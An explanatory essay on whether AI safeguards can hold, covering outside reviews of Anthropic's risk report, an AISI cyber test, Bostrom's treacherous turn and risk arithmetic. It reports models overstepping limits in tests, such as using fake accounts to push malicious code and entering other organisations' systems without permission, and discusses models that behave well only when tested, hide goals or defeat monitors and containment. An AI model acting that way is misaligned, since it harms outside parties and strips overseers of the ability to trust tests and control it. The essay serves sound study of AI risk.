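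Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company gives up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun giving some outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which should make claims about pauses easier to check.

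### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

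METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement made before the company offered evaluators wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its own conclusions.

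Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models not being misaligned, and METR found that part inadequate. The main remaining reason for confidence is the models' limited capability.

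A takeover attempt by current models would probably fail because they are too weak, but the next model may not be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

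A test by AISI suggests how quickly a limit on capability can disappear. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had hardened the network and hadn't planted any way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to beat even its small, weakly defended network.

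The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. Even so, a developer can no longer count on a well-built network being too hard for its models to break into. The result doesn't show that Astra could escape from OpenAI's containment, which has monitors that can raise an alarm and stop a model. Even Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the laboratories, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. It is harder to know whether they will work on the next ones.

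### Testing safeguards on weaker systems

Nobody can safely test a safeguard against superintelligence, because the test requires a superintelligence that might get past it. If the safeguard fails, there may be no chance to repair it and try again. Developers therefore have to test on weaker systems and extrapolate. OpenAI's practice of having its strongest models attack their own containment is sensible, but each result applies only to models of that strength. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on AISI's hardest network would have given the false impression that it was secure.

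Tests can also do harm when the model is well below superintelligence. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

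Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of about 141,000 records. It later scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

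AISI no longer switches on internet access as a standard part of these tests. Sealing a test off makes it safer, but may also help a model recognise that it is being tested. That matters because a misaligned AI could make what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a *treacherous turn*. It would cooperate while it was weak, behave better as it got smarter, and attack without warning once it was strong enough to win. Such an AI would be expected to have a long record of good behaviour, as would a safe one.

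Bostrom pointed out that this needn't involve deception. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to be useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it may find that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal has not changed, and honest answers to every question in the early tests might not have revealed the problem.

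How much a clean test result is worth depends on how likely the test is to expose a misaligned model. Suppose developers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes:

| Chance that the test exposes a misaligned model | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

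If a model can always tell when it is being tested, and behaves well whenever it is, passing provides no evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

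A decent reply to Bostrom is that an AI will probably be a clumsy deceiver before it is a good one, so a misaligned model should reveal itself at some point as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's agents did little to hide from humans in July, and the company has tightened its safeguards since. But developers respond to bad behaviour by training models not to show it, which may remove the bad goals or only teach the model where it must be careful. A clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe the more often developers train against what the same tests find.

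### A small risk repeated every year

Even a safeguard that works well now has to keep working. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways in which humanity could survive AI into four groups:

- technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humans ban the research that would make it so
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity
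- humans can reliably detect and disable any that do

Laboratory safeguards are mostly an attempt at the last of these. "Reliably" is a demanding word, because it covers every dangerous system for as long as people go on building them. If safeguards fail with probability *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance that they last *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Yearly chance of failure | Still holding after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
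|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the risk of disaster is 1% each year, humanity has about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for a century. Raising that chance to 90% would require keeping the yearly risk down to about one in a thousand. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in models that exist today, so nobody is close to measuring a risk that small in a superintelligence.

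The yearly risk won't stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is about 2%. If it starts at 0.1% but doubles every year because the systems keep getting stronger, the chance of lasting ten years is 28%. Whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they restrain therefore matters much more than how good they are at the start.

OpenAI hopes to keep the risk low by combining alignment, containment, filters and monitoring. If each failed 10% of the time and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. Failures in ordinary accidents may be roughly independent in this way. But a superintelligence would be looking for a way past all four at once, and whatever made it good enough to beat one would probably help it beat the others. If there is a 1% chance that a model could defeat all four and would try to,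 the total risk is at least 1%, no matter how small the product of the separate failure rates is.

### Holding out until something better arrives

Supporters of safeguards can reply that the safeguards only have to hold until researchers find better methods, or until humans have aligned AI systems that can take over much of the work of guarding against dangerous ones. With a 1% yearly risk of failure, safeguards have a 95% chance of lasting five years. If aligned systems then cut the risk to 0.01% a year, the chance of getting through the whole century is about 94%, compared with 37% if the risk stays at 1%.

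This is a good answer to the arithmetic. It also fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's view that an AI protects its own goals. An aligned superintelligence would try to stay aligned and to stop misaligned rivals, so the risk could fall sharply once an aligned one existed. Amodei similarly writes that AI systems pointed in the right direction may be among the best tools for defending against those that others build carelessly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up.

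People disagree mostly about how long AI progress would have to be slowed. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland answers that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research, because he doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down on its own, and he concludes that it would probably need an agreement with China.

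Developers would also have to recognise an aligned successor when they had one. A misaligned AI that hid its goals until it could act on them would pass the same tests, and a misaligned AI that had helped to design the successor could have passed on its own goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Developers could reduce this danger by getting as much alignment research as possible from systems too weak to gain from sabotage. METR's finding that the July models were probably safe because of their limits suggests that such systems exist. But they may not be good enough at research to finish the work, and each more capable generation is harder to trust with it.

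Finally, safeguards at one laboratory don't protect against a failure at another. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of failure per year, the chance that all of them get through five years without one is 78%, compared with 95% for a single developer. If one fails, the others might still be able to help contain the failure. But a company that slows down to lower its own risk may give the lead to a less careful rival. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself, and that the technical and political tools for slowing down together don't yet exist.
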